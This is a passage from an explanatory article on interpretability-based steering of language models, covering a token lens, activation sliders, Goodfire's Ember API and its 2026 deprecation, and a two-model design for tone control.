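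The lens is less likely than an NLA to produce false details, because it is a fixed calculation and doesn't use a second language model to write plausible prose. But it outputs only a list of words, and the reader has to work out how they are connected. If "trick" is on the list, the model could be planning a deception, or the text could be about card games. The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so anyone can try the method without access to Claude.

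Using these directions for sliders also calls for caution. When Anthropic stopped Claude from using them, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning. Pushing hard along the same directions might also damage the reasoning and leave the prose intact, and a user who judged the result by its style wouldn't notice.

### What people can use now

Goodfire made the most serious attempt to sell internal controls for language models. It first released a chat interface for Llama 3 8B in September 2024. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes how the interface estimated which features had contributed most to a chosen word and let users raise or lower them. Goodfire found that raising one feature was usually enough to add a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour often meant lowering several near-duplicate features.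 It then offered the controls for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B through an API called Ember. Goodfire named Rakuten and two AI safety organisations, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, among its early users.

Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, but let safety researchers request access to them. It also filtered what users typed and what the model wrote. This was a sensible second check, because feature labels are often wrong, so a harmful feature might have had a harmless name. These restrictions also limit legitimate users, such as a novelist who wants a more menacing villain.

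In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had deprecated the demo interface and the API, but gave no reason in its notice. It has also retired the Paint With Ember demo. The company continued its interpretability research, publishing work the same month on recording activations from a trillion-parameter model.

No provider of the strongest commercial models appears to let customers read or change activations. Anthropic does both in its own audits, but the NLAs it released are for open models. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that Neuronpedia would host them, and the site also shows Jacobian lens readings for open models. The leading commercial models have also lost many of their sampling settings, which leaves customers with written instructions, output formats and a setting for reasoning effort.

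A designer who wants sliders that steer activations therefore has to use an open model, which may be worse at the rest of the job. The designer could divide the work by having a strong commercial model write the letter from the long specification, then having a small open model rewrite only the finished letter, with its tone set by a slider. The program would need to check that the rewrite kept every name, date and amount. None of the user studies described here tested this arrangement.
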